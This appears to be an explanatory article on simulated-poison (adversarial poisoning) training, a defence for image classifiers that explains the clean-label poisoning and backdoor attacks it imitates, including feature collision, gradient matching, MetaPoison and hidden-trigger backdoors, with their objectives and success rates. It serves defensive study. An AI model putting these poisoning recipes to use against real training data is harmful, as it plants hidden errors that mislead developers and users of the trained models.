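# Adversarial poisoning training: defending a network by simulating data poisons during training

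## What is data poisoning, and which attacks does this defence imitate?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker who cannot change the finished model alters some of its training examples so that it later makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. Developers of neural networks collect training data in bulk from the web, where anyone can post a picture, and there are too many pictures to check. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Open Images, a dataset of about nine million pictures, many from unknown sources. It also cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than any other attack on their models.

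Simulated-poison training is a defence against data poisoning. While a network trains, the defender repeatedly runs small poisoning attacks on it and trains it on the results with correct labels, so that it stops reacting to them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues developed the method in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), calling it "adversarial poisoning" and "poison immunity". Because the defence consists of running known attacks, judging it requires understanding how those attacks work.

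Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, which a developer can notice before release. The attacks relevant here do not affect general accuracy. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one image in advance, such as a photograph of a particular suitcase, and makes the trained model give it a wrong label of the attacker's choice without altering the photograph. In a backdoor attack, the model misclassifies any input that carries the attacker's trigger, such as a small coloured patch. A backdoor therefore works on images the attacker has never seen, but someone has to add the trigger to them.

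In both families, the more worrying poisons are clean-label ones, which are slightly altered training images that still match their labels. A person checking the data would accept them. The attacker needs no access to the labelling process and can just post the images online for a data-collecting program to find.

### The standard test case

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frog, dog and airplane. In the usual test, the attacker may alter 500 of them, a poison budget of 1%. The attacker may change each colour value in a pixel, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 16 (the perturbation bound, ε = 16). The victim then trains a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, which reaches about 92% accuracy on unaltered test images (clean accuracy).

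The attack success rate measures how often the model assigns the label the attacker wanted, so misclassification as some third class does not count. For targeted attacks, Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials per experiment, each with a new target, wrong label, set of poisons and starting network. Each trial therefore changes the rate by five percentage points. For backdoor attacks, they added the trigger to 1,000 test images in each trial and counted how many the model misclassified.

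How hard the attacker's job is depends on what the victim does with the data:

- **Transfer:** the victim takes an existing network and retrains only its last layer.
- **Fine-tuning:** the victim starts from an existing network and retrains all its layers.
- **From scratch:** the victim trains a new network from random weights.

The less the victim retrains, the better the attacker can predict the outcome.

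Published success rates often don't hold in other setups. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several attacks under their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. When the victim used ordinary data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Poisoning the same percentage of the training data, such as 1%, can also produce quite different success rates in small and large datasets. A low success rate against a defended model is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended rate from the same setup. Geiping and colleagues ran their attacks in one common framework and generally made them stronger than in the original papers, reasoning that almost any defence breaks an attack that only just works.

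### The attacker's two-level problem

Let F(x, θ) be the network's output for image x when its weights are θ, and let the loss 𝓛 measure how far that output is from a given label. The attacker has a target image x^t and a wrong label y^adv, and adds a perturbation Δᵢ to training image xᵢ. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the problem, for a single target, as

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

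Every entry of Δ must stay within ±ε, and Δᵢ must be zero except on the P images the attacker controls. In the standard case N is 50,000 and P is 500.

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, with correct labels, and the left-hand part is the attacker's aim. The target does not appear in the training data, so the attacker can change the network's prediction for it only through the weights that training produces.

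Solving this two-level problem exactly takes a lot of computation. To improve one pixel of one poison, the attacker has to know how changing that pixel would shift the final weights, which means tracing derivatives back through the whole of training. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts this at around 100,000 steps for its setup. Researchers had solved the problem for simpler models such as support vector machines, but not for deep networks. Even an exact solution would fit only one training run, and the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim will present the images. Every practical recipe (an algorithm for crafting poisons) replaces the two-level problem with one that takes less computation.

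### Feature collision and its refinements

The oldest of the clean-label recipes considered here comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. An image classifier's last layer is a linear classifier: it draws flat boundaries between classes in a space of features, and all the earlier layers serve to turn a picture into a point f(x) in that space. The attacker takes a base image b from the class whose label they want, and looks for a poison p that resembles b as a picture but sits next to the target t as a point:

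$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

The number β sets how strongly the search penalises visible changes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) gives an example in which the poisons look like frogs and are labelled "frog", but their features lie around those of one particular airplane. Training moves the boundary until the poisons fall on the frog side, so the network classifies the airplane as a frog too.

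In the transfer setting, one poison can be enough. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a dog-versus-fish classifier 1,099 times, using a single poison each time, and every attack succeeded. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while test accuracy dropped by only 0.2%. They caution that this task was easy to attack because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), enough to fit any labels. When they retrained all the layers, the boundary hardly moved. The early layers instead moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs, so the target airplane stayed on its own side of the boundary. To get around this, they needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

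Feature collision also requires the attacker to know f. Two images that coincide in one network's feature space may lie well apart in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surrounded the target and no longer tried to land on it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, rests on a small geometric fact: a linear classifier that gives k points the same label also gives that label to every weighted average of them. So the attacker adjusts the poisons p₁ to p_k, together with weights c₁ to c_k, to minimise

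$$\frac{\big\|f(t)-\sum_{j}c_j\,f(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(t)\|^2},\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1$$

summed over several stand-in networks that the attacker has trained. No single poison has to be close to the target. The attack succeeded more than half the time against networks the attacker could not inspect, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) identified a flaw in Convex Polytope in their paper *Bullseye Polytope*. The search stops as soon as the target is inside the ring of poisons, because the formula is then satisfied. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different network may place it outside. Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the middle. This also removes the slowest part of the computation: ten poisons took seven minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 603 minutes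 for Convex Polytope. Geiping and colleagues used Bullseye Polytope as their main collision attack when they tested the defence, in both the transfer and fine-tuning settings. They also ran Poison Frogs in the transfer setting, replacing the penalty β with the hard bound ε.

### Gradient matching and unrolled training

Collision attacks assume that the feature space stays roughly fixed while the victim trains, but it changes when the victim trains from scratch. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues tested the Poison Frogs and Bullseye objectives on ResNet-18s trained from random weights, and they succeeded 1.25% and 3.75% of the time. Their own method, gradient matching, reached 90%.

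The reasoning behind it starts from an attack that clean-label rules forbid. If the attacker could slip the target itself into the training set under the wrong label, training would do the rest. At each step the victim computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the loss fastest, and moves the weights so as to lower the loss. The mislabelled target would add its own gradient to that calculation. The attacker cannot insert the target, but can shape permitted images so that their gradient points the same way. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled target, and g_p for the summed gradient of the poisons under their correct labels:

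$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The attacker then minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Only their direction matters, because gradients vary greatly in length during training.

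The attacker trains one clean network, freezes it and computes g_t. Starting from random perturbations, they take 250 small steps that lower 𝓑, clipping the perturbations back to ±ε after each step. They repeat this from eight random starts and keep the best set. At every step they also flip and crop the poisons at random, as a victim would. This raised the success rate against a victim who used augmentation from 32.5% to 91.25%.

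*Witches' Brew* proves that if the training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the victim's steps are small enough, each ordinary training step also lowers the loss on the wrong label. The alignment is not guaranteed to last, because the attacker aligned the gradients at one setting of the weights and the victim's network passes through thousands of others. In the paper's measurements, though, the alignment averaged over each pass through the data stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after the early phase. For networks with few trainable weights, such as when only the last layer is trained, the defence paper replaces the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients, so its results list two versions of the attack.

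MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, stays closer to the original two-level problem. The attacker does not differentiate through all of training but looks only a couple of steps ahead:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),\qquad X_p\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

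Here X_p is the set of poisons, 𝓛_train is the loss on the training set that contains them, 𝓛_adv is the loss on the target under the wrong label, and α and β are step sizes. The attacker simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures 𝓛_adv, and adjusts the poisons to lower it. Poisons made against one network failed on others, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and restarted each from new random weights when it finished training.

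MetaPoison was the first clean-label recipe to work on networks trained from scratch. According to *Witches' Brew*, it uses as much computation as roughly 8,900 passes of normal training. Poisoning ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, would take more than 500 GPU-days, compared with under four GPU-hours for gradient matching. For their tests of the defence, Geiping and colleagues downloaded MetaPoison datasets instead of crafting their own. Those poisons have ε = 8 plus a slight colour shift, so the MetaPoison figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

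### Backdoors, visible and hidden

The original backdoor attack needs no optimisation. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small pattern onto some training images and changed their labels, so the network learned to associate the pattern with the new label. Their road-sign detector classified over 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. In a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

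Anyone looking through the training images could spot the wrong labels or the sticker. A variant keeps the labels correct and pastes the patch only onto images of the class the attacker wants the model to output. Geiping and colleagues tested their defence against this kind of attack, using a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of 5% of the training images. The patch is still visible, and the bound ε does not apply to it, so the attacker can change those few pixels by any amount.

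Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the patch from the training data altogether. They applied feature collision to a patched image. Let s̃ be an image of the class under attack with the trigger pasted on, and b an untouched image of the class the attacker wants. The poison z solves

$$\arg\min_{z}\;\|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-b\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

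The image z looks normal and correctly labelled, and the attacker keeps the trigger secret until using it. Saha and colleagues drew fresh images and patch positions at every step of the search so that the backdoor would work on new images and with the patch in any position. In tests on pairs of ImageNet classes, a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy on patched images from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. Like other collision attacks, this one becomes less effective when the victim retrains more layers.

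*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) keeps this attack's hidden trigger but matches gradients instead of features, with g_t now averaged over many triggered images under the wrong label. It also poisons the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and retrains the stand-in network several times on the unfinished poisons. In the standard CIFAR-10 case, with a network trained from scratch, 85% of triggered images received the attacker's label, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 92.2%. With only 50 poisons, 25% of triggered images received the attacker's label.

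Geiping and colleagues imitated Hidden Trigger Backdoor and the visible patch in their defence, but not Sleeper Agent, which is the harder test because it works on networks trained from scratch. More clean-label backdoors have appeared since, such as Narcissus and FFCBA, which the 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists in its bibliography alongside Sleeper Agent.

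### Why ordinary adversarial training answers a different threat

Simulated-poison training borrows its form from an older defence, which deals with attacks at test time. In those attacks, known as evasion attacks, the model is already finished, and the attacker makes a barely visible change to an input so that the model misreads that same input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence as a min-max problem:

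$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, typically all those within ±ε, and the outer average runs over images x and correct labels y from the data distribution 𝒟. The inner maximum is the attack, in which the defender looks for the small change to each training image that raises the model's loss the most. The defender does this by stepping along the gradient several times and clipping the result back into S (projected gradient descent). The outer minimum is normal training on the altered images with their correct labels. This training method is the standard defence against evasion, but it substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

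In this formula, δ changes x, the loss is computed on that same x, and the weights stay fixed while the attacker searches for δ. A poisoner instead alters one image to change how the network classifies another, and the effect depends on weights that are still to be trained. Zhu and colleagues stress that a poisoner has to guess where the decision boundary will lie after the victim has trained on the poison, whereas an evasion attacker faces a fixed boundary.

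The attack generally works because the network learns to classify the poison correctly, as a frog, and in doing so changes how it classifies the airplane. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label altered frogs "frog", which the attacker also wants. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that it still offers some protection against poisons, though it reduces accuracy. They changed the inner attack, so that the defender uses a poisoning recipe to perturb some images in the batch and make the network misclassify others, instead of raising the loss on the perturbed images themselves.

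## How are poisons made and used inside each training batch?

To train a neural network, a developer draws a small random batch of data, computes the loss on it, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats with the next batch. Simulated-poison training adds a step before the weights are adjusted, in which the developer uses some images in the batch to attack the others. Geiping and colleagues published two versions of the method, in a short workshop paper in 2021 and a longer preprint in 2022. The procedure is much the same in both, but the mathematical definition of its goal differs.

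### One batch, step by step

In the CIFAR-10 experiments a batch holds 128 images. The main setting that the defender has to choose is the split probability s (the workshop paper calls it p), which was 0.75 for targeted attacks. With gradient matching as the simulated recipe, the defender does the following:

1. Draw 128 images and their labels from the training set, which may already contain an attacker's poisons.
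2. Assign each image at random. With probability s it joins the poison part, x_p. Otherwise it becomes a surrogate target, x_t, in place of the image a real attacker would have chosen. At s = 0.75 this gives about 96 poisons and 32 surrogate targets, though the split typically varies by about five images from batch to batch.
3. Pick a wrong label for the surrogate targets. The defender uses whichever label occurs most often in the poison part. Suppose it is "ship".
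4. Run a poisoning attack for five steps. The attack changes the pixels of the 96 images, by at most 16 each way, so that training on them would push the current network towards classifying the 32 surrogate targets as ships.
5. Join the two parts into one batch of 128 again, with the original label on every image. A perturbed frog is still labelled "frog", and a surrogate target that shows a truck is labelled "truck".
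6. Update the weights once on this batch, as in normal training.

The defender then throws the perturbations away and starts again with the next batch. With η for the learning rate (the size of the weight change), the update in step 6 is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{128}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{poison part}}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),y_p\big)+\sum_{\text{targets}}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_t\big)\Big]$$

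The label "ship" from step 3 does not appear in it. The defender uses that label only to set the attack's goal. The workshop paper's notation is easy to misread here, because y_t means the wrong labels drawn in step 3 in the appendix pseudocode but the correct labels in the main text's objective. Training on the wrong labels would teach the model the very errors the attacker wants. The surrounding text makes clear that the defender trains the model to classify both poisons and targets correctly.

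One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images takes 391 such batches. The experiments used 40 passes, so the defender runs roughly 15,600 small attacks while training one network. Each image appears about 30 times as a simulated poison, with a new perturbation and a different set of targets each time, and about ten times as an unaltered surrogate target.

The value of s should not be close to 0 or 1, because the batch would then contain almost no perturbed images or almost no targets for the poisons to attack, respectively. Geiping and colleagues used 0.75 against all targeted attacks and 0.5 against backdoors. The workshop paper also tried values from 0.25 to 0.875 to measure the trade-off between protection and clean accuracy.

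### The five attack steps

In gradient matching, the default recipe, the defender perturbs the images to align their gradient g_p with g_t, which here is the gradient of the surrogate targets when labeled "ship".

The weights and the surrogate targets stay fixed during the five steps, so g_t doesn't change. At each step the defender computes g_p, measures the angle between g_p and g_t, and works out how each pixel of each poison affects that angle. This last calculation requires a second derivative, because g_p is already a gradient with respect to the weights and the defender differentiates it again with respect to the pixels. The defender then updates the pixels with signed Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and is used here only to determine whether each pixel's value goes up or down. Finally, the defender clips any change larger than 16 back to that bound.

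The direction of the matching needs care, because two papers state it the wrong way round. The workshop paper describes gradient matching as a search that "minimizes the cosine similarity" of the gradients. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, use almost the same words, although the equation they refer to requires the two gradients to be approximately equal. In fact the attack maximises the similarity. A single training step shows why. If the victim moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_p, the loss on the target under the wrong label changes, to a first approximation, by

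$$-\eta\,\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle$$

The attacker wants this loss to fall, so the inner product must be positive, and for gradients of a given length it is largest when they point in the same direction. If the defender minimised the similarity instead, the simulated poisons would push the targets away from the wrong label, and the network would be training against images that help it. The original attack paper, *Witches' Brew*, minimises one minus the cosine similarity, which is equivalent to maximising the similarity. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) defines the matching loss the same way.

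The labels in the workshop formula are also consistent with the maximising version. The formula computes the target's gradient using the poison's label, which is normally wrong for the target. The poison's gradient therefore has to align with the target's for training on the poison to teach the network to give the target that label.

### How the simulated attack differs from a real one

Owning the network gives the defender a large advantage over the attacker, because the simulated attack can run on the current weights instead of a stand-in model. The simulated attack can also be short and still useful, because each poison only has to work for one update, whereas the attacker's poisons have to keep working through thousands of changes to the weights. Ordinary adversarial training also uses short attacks, such as the seven steps per batch that Mądry and colleagues took on CIFAR-10.

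| | Real gradient-matching attack | Simulated attack at s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Network used for crafting | A clean stand-in | The defender's own network, at its current weights |
| Attack steps | 250, from each of 8 random starts | 5 |
| Targets | 1 | About 32 |
| Altered images | 500 of 50,000 | About 96 of every 128 |
| Altered images that carry the wrong label | All of them | Typically about 15 of the 96 |
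| How long the poisons last | The whole of training | One update |

The simulated attack differs from the real one most in its labels. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues select training images that already have the label the attacker wants, so if the aim is to have a target classified as a ship, every poison is a picture of a ship. The defender can't do this with a random batch, because with ten equally common classes, a poison part of 96 images contains fewer than ten per class on average, and usually around 15 with the most common label. Choosing that label as the attacker's goal is the closest the defender can come to the real attack without rearranging the data, but it still leaves more than 80 poisons with other labels.

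Those 80 images are hard to turn into effective poisons. Training on an image labelled "frog" raises the network's score for "frog" on that image and lowers its score for "ship", which is the reverse of the simulated attack's goal for its targets. The perturbation has to compensate for this through the network's earlier layers. On average, about three of the 32 surrogate targets will already be ships, so the attack's "wrong" label is correct for them. The workshop paper's algorithm does not remove these targets.

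Most real poisons also contribute little to an attack, so the simulated ones are not necessarily much weaker. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of the 500 images in a gradient-matching attack on a network trained from scratch, to find the smallest group that could cause the misclassification alone. About 8% of the poisons, or 40 images, were enough. Their explanation is that only some images can be altered enough, within the bound, for their gradient to closely match the target's. The same limit should apply to the images in a defender's batch, though they measured finished attacks, not simulated ones.

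The simulated attack is far denser than a real one. With a poison budget of 1%, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 poisons on average, while the defender puts in 96. A real attack repeats a weak signal throughout training, whereas the defender uses a strong signal in every batch, with a new set of targets and often a new wrong label.

The defender can replace gradient matching with another recipe and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. In Fowl and Geiping's code library *data poisoning*, the user changes one part of a setting's name, for example from "wb" (for *Witches' Brew*) to "fc" (for feature collision). The defender looks two training steps ahead to simulate MetaPoison, and pastes on random patches without any optimisation to defend against simple backdoors.

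### The objective in the 2021 paper

The workshop paper states the goal for one pair of images, a poison and a target:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),y_p\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t+\Delta_t,\theta),y_t\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad(\Delta_p,\Delta_t)\in\arg\min_{\Delta_p,\Delta_t\in S}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x_p+\Delta_p,\;x_t+\Delta_t,\;\theta)$$

The average 𝔼 runs over random pairs of images with their correct labels, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. In the first line, the defender looks for weights that classify both images correctly after the attack. The second line is the attack, where 𝓛_adv is the objective of whichever poisoning method the defender simulates. For gradient matching, 𝓛_adv is one minus the cosine similarity, and Δ_t is zero because a targeted attacker does not alter the target. For a backdoor, Δ_t is the trigger.

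The algorithm follows this formula closely. Splitting the batch supplies the two kinds of image, the five attack steps approximate the second line, and the weight update works on the first. The weighting differs slightly. The formula counts the loss on the poison and the loss on the target equally, but a batch of 128 at s = 0.75 contains three times as many poisons as targets, so the algorithm gives the poisons three quarters of the weight. It matches the formula exactly only at s = 0.5.

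Ordinary adversarial training is a special case. Suppose the simulated attacker has no interest in making one image affect another, and just wants to raise the loss on both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_p+\Delta_p,\theta),y_p\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t+\Delta_t,\theta),y_t\big)$$

Minimising this quantity means maximising the two losses. Each perturbation appears in only one of them, so the problem splits into two separate searches, one per image, for the change that raises that image's own loss the most. Putting the results into the first line gives

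$$\min_\theta\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\Delta\in S}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta,\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

which is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, apart from a factor of two that does not affect which weights are best. With a poisoning recipe the search no longer splits up in this way. In gradient matching, the best perturbation for a picture of a frog depends on which targets are in the batch, which wrong label the defender has picked, and how the other poisons are changing.

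### The game in the 2022 preprint

In their 2022 preprint, Geiping and colleagues present the defence as a game in which the attacker and the defender both perturb the data. The defender's perturbation appears in the equations, but the algorithm never computes it. The algorithm perturbs data only to simulate the attack, and the defender responds by changing the weights.

The 2021 objective therefore describes what happens during training more accurately than the 2022 equations do. Implementing those equations literally would require adding a search for helpful perturbations, which would produce a different defence from the one Geiping and colleagues tested.

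The 2021 workshop paper calls the contest between attacker and defender a "mini-max game", which normally means that one player minimises exactly what the other maximises. That is true of ordinary adversarial training, but here the attacker minimises a matching loss and the defender minimises a classification loss, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 paper by Bal and colleagues on a later defence against poisoned labels, explicitly describes training as a non-zero-sum Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first, the other responds, and their aims are not exact opposites.

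### What the procedure approximates

The algorithm does not fully solve even the 2021 objective. Five steps will rarely find the best perturbations, so the defender trains against reasonably good poisons rather than the worst possible ones. If a slower search could find a much stronger attack within the same bound, this training would give no guarantee against it.

The attack is also based only on the current weights. A real attacker cares about the network at the end of training, but with gradient matching the defender only checks whether the poisons push the network in the wrong direction now, and never finds out whether the 96 images would have made it classify the 32 surrogate targets as ships. The simulated version of MetaPoison looks ahead only two updates, out of roughly 15,600 in a full run.

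A less obvious approximation concerns the weight update. The perturbations depend on the weights, because the defender crafted them against the current network, and slightly different weights would have led to slightly different poisons. The full derivative of the loss on a poison therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\Delta(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta}$$

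The algorithm uses the first part and drops the second, treating the finished poisons as ordinary photographs. Ordinary adversarial training takes the same shortcut, but there Mądry and colleagues can justify it with Danskin's theorem. If the perturbation already maximises the loss, a small change in it has no first-order effect on the loss, so the second part vanishes.

The argument does not apply to simulated poisons. Their perturbations are chosen to maximise the similarity of two gradients, so the classification loss need not be flat at that point. The second part of the gradient is therefore generally not zero, and an update that omits it would not follow the exact gradient of the 2021 objective even if the inner attack were perfect. Including it would mean differentiating through all five attack steps, each of which already contains a second derivative. The defender also does not differentiate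 through later training, which would be necessary to choose current weights based on how well they will withstand poisons several hundred updates later.

The procedure comes from the objective, but only experiments with real poisons can show whether it works.

### What the defender has to know

The defender has to assume a perturbation bound ε. In the experiments, the simulated attacks used ε = 16, the same value as the standard gradient-matching attack. In practice, the defender doesn't know how far an attacker has altered the images, so the bound is a guess about how much change would escape notice. The defender also has to guess the kind of attack when choosing a recipe to simulate.

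The algorithm treats the label that came with each image as the "correct label", since the defender has no other. This is harmless with clean-label poisons. But if an attacker has mislabelled some images, as in the original BadNets attack, the defender perturbs those images and trains on their wrong labels.

Several things that other defences depend on are unnecessary here:

- The defender needs no set of images known to be clean, and no clean network trained in advance. The simulated attacks use whatever is in the batch.
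- The defender does not have to know the attacker's target or trigger, because the surrogate targets change with every batch.
- The defender does not have to know how many poisons there are, or which images they are. By comparison, when Geiping and colleagues tested defences that filter out suspicious images, they gave those defences the exact number of poisons so that each could perform at its best.

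Yang and colleagues, a separate group who later re-ran the defence, similarly assume that the defender has no extra clean data and does not know the target. They assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence in use, but cannot influence the starting weights or how the defender draws the batches. In simulated-poison training, the attacker therefore cannot choose which part of a batch a real poison ends up in.

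The defender does not know which images are real poisons, so those images go through the same procedure as the rest. In about three quarters of its appearances, a real poison receives a second perturbation on top of the attacker's. The defender measures the bound from the image as it arrived, so if both use ε = 16, a pixel can differ by up to 32 from its value in the original photograph. In the remaining quarter, about ten times in a 40-pass run, the poison serves as a surrogate target. The network then trains on it exactly as the attacker made it, so the defence does not work by keeping real poisons out of training.

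## Why would training on simulated poisons make a network ignore real ones?

The defender discards each simulated poison after one update, so the simulated attacks can protect images the defender has never seen only by having a lasting effect on the network's weights. Geiping and colleagues describe this effect as desensitising the network, but they do not prove why it happens. Several explanations are possible, and much of the evidence for them comes from experiments on undefended networks.

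### Opposing gradients

The simplest explanation is that the surrogate targets, which keep their correct labels, cancel the poisons' effect. Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and frogs, and the surrogate target is a dog, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.2 (cat), 0.7 (dog) and 0.1 (frog). With the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's three output scores is the list of probabilities minus a list that has 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. For the wrong label "cat" and the true label "dog" this gives

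$$a=(-0.8,\;0.7,\;0.1),\qquad b=(0.2,\;-0.3,\;0.1)$$

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{-0.16-0.21+0.01}{\sqrt{1.14}\,\sqrt{0.14}}\approx-0.90$$

Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the label "cat" raises the cat score and lowers the dog score, while the label "dog" does the reverse. A simulated poison changes the weights roughly as the dog image would if it were labelled "cat". The same batch also contains the dog image with its true label, which changes the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the papers on the defence.

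The angle between the two gradients for the last layer's weights is the same as the angle between the two score gradients, because each weight gradient is a score gradient multiplied by the same image features. In earlier layers the angle can differ. With only two classes, the gradients would point in exactly opposite directions in every layer.

The strength of the two pushes also depends on how far the attack has got:

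| Probabilities (cat, dog, frog) | Length of wrong-label gradient | Length of true-label gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 1.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

When the network gives a dog image a high probability of being a dog, training on the true label hardly changes the weights. As the poisons start to work, the true-label gradient grows, and by the time the network rates "cat" as more likely than "dog", it is larger than the wrong-label gradient. A real poison's gradient can be smaller than the wrong-label gradient, because gradient matching copies only that gradient's direction.

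However, cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary training also shows the network every image under its true label, so it provides the correcting push without any defence. The defence adds simulated poisons, which train the network towards weights at which a perturbed cat no longer affects how it classifies a dog. The attacker's real target also has no correctly labelled copy in the training set, so any correction has to come from other images that resemble it.

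The alignment measurements that Geiping and colleagues made for *Witches' Brew* suggest that such images do supply an opposing gradient. Alignment was negative on clean data, so normal training was already working against the attack, and the poisons had to overcome it. If opposing gradients explain the defence, alignment should turn negative again when a defended network is trained on poisoned data. Geiping and colleagues did not report that measurement.

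More recent support comes from attacks on undefended networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data from different random starts and recorded how often each test image received the right label over 40 passes. Images that the networks classified correctly through almost all of training were harder to poison. For some classes, the attack success rate on these images was as low as 47%, compared with 94% for images whose classification was unsteady. This fits the idea that a strong, consistent push towards the true label protects an image. But the steady images may simply lie further from the decision boundary, in which case the attacker would have to move them more, regardless of the gradients.

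Geiping and colleagues also noticed that defended networks are less overconfident on clean images. That fits the table above, where less confident predictions produce larger true-label gradients. It is weak evidence, though, because training on heavily perturbed batches might make a network less confident for many other reasons.

### Changed features

Geiping and colleagues looked for a more lasting change by plotting the features of defended and undefended ResNet-18s. For one plot they ran Bullseye Polytope with 500 poisons. They projected every image onto a plane with one axis along the line between the average features of the poisons' class and those of the target's class, and the other at right angles to it. The height of each point shows the probability the network gives to the poisons' class, according to the main text, or to the target's class, according to the caption. The description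 of the results fits the main text.

In the undefended network, the poisons overlap the target on the plane but keep a high probability for their own label. The network has learned to give that region of feature space the poisons' label, so it gives the target that label too. In the defended network, the poisons no longer cluster around the target. The few that come near it drop in height, meaning the network puts them in the target's class despite the labels they carried in training. This is the reverse of what the attacker wanted, which was to have the target classified with the poisons. Geiping and colleagues compare these poisons to mislabeled images of the target's class.

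This does not quite match the training objective, because the network classifies the target correctly by misclassifying some poisons. It may do so because it cannot easily memorise an individual image that appears with a new perturbation most of the time, so it relies on the image's features instead. Geiping and colleagues did not test this explanation.

When gradient matching is used against a victim trained from scratch, the poisons cluster on the opposite side of feature space from the target instead of colliding with it. In the undefended network, the decision boundary shifts until the target is on the wrong side. In the defended network, the poisons still cluster, but the boundary no longer shifts with them, and the network again assigns stray poisons to the target's class. The defence must therefore do more than prevent collisions.

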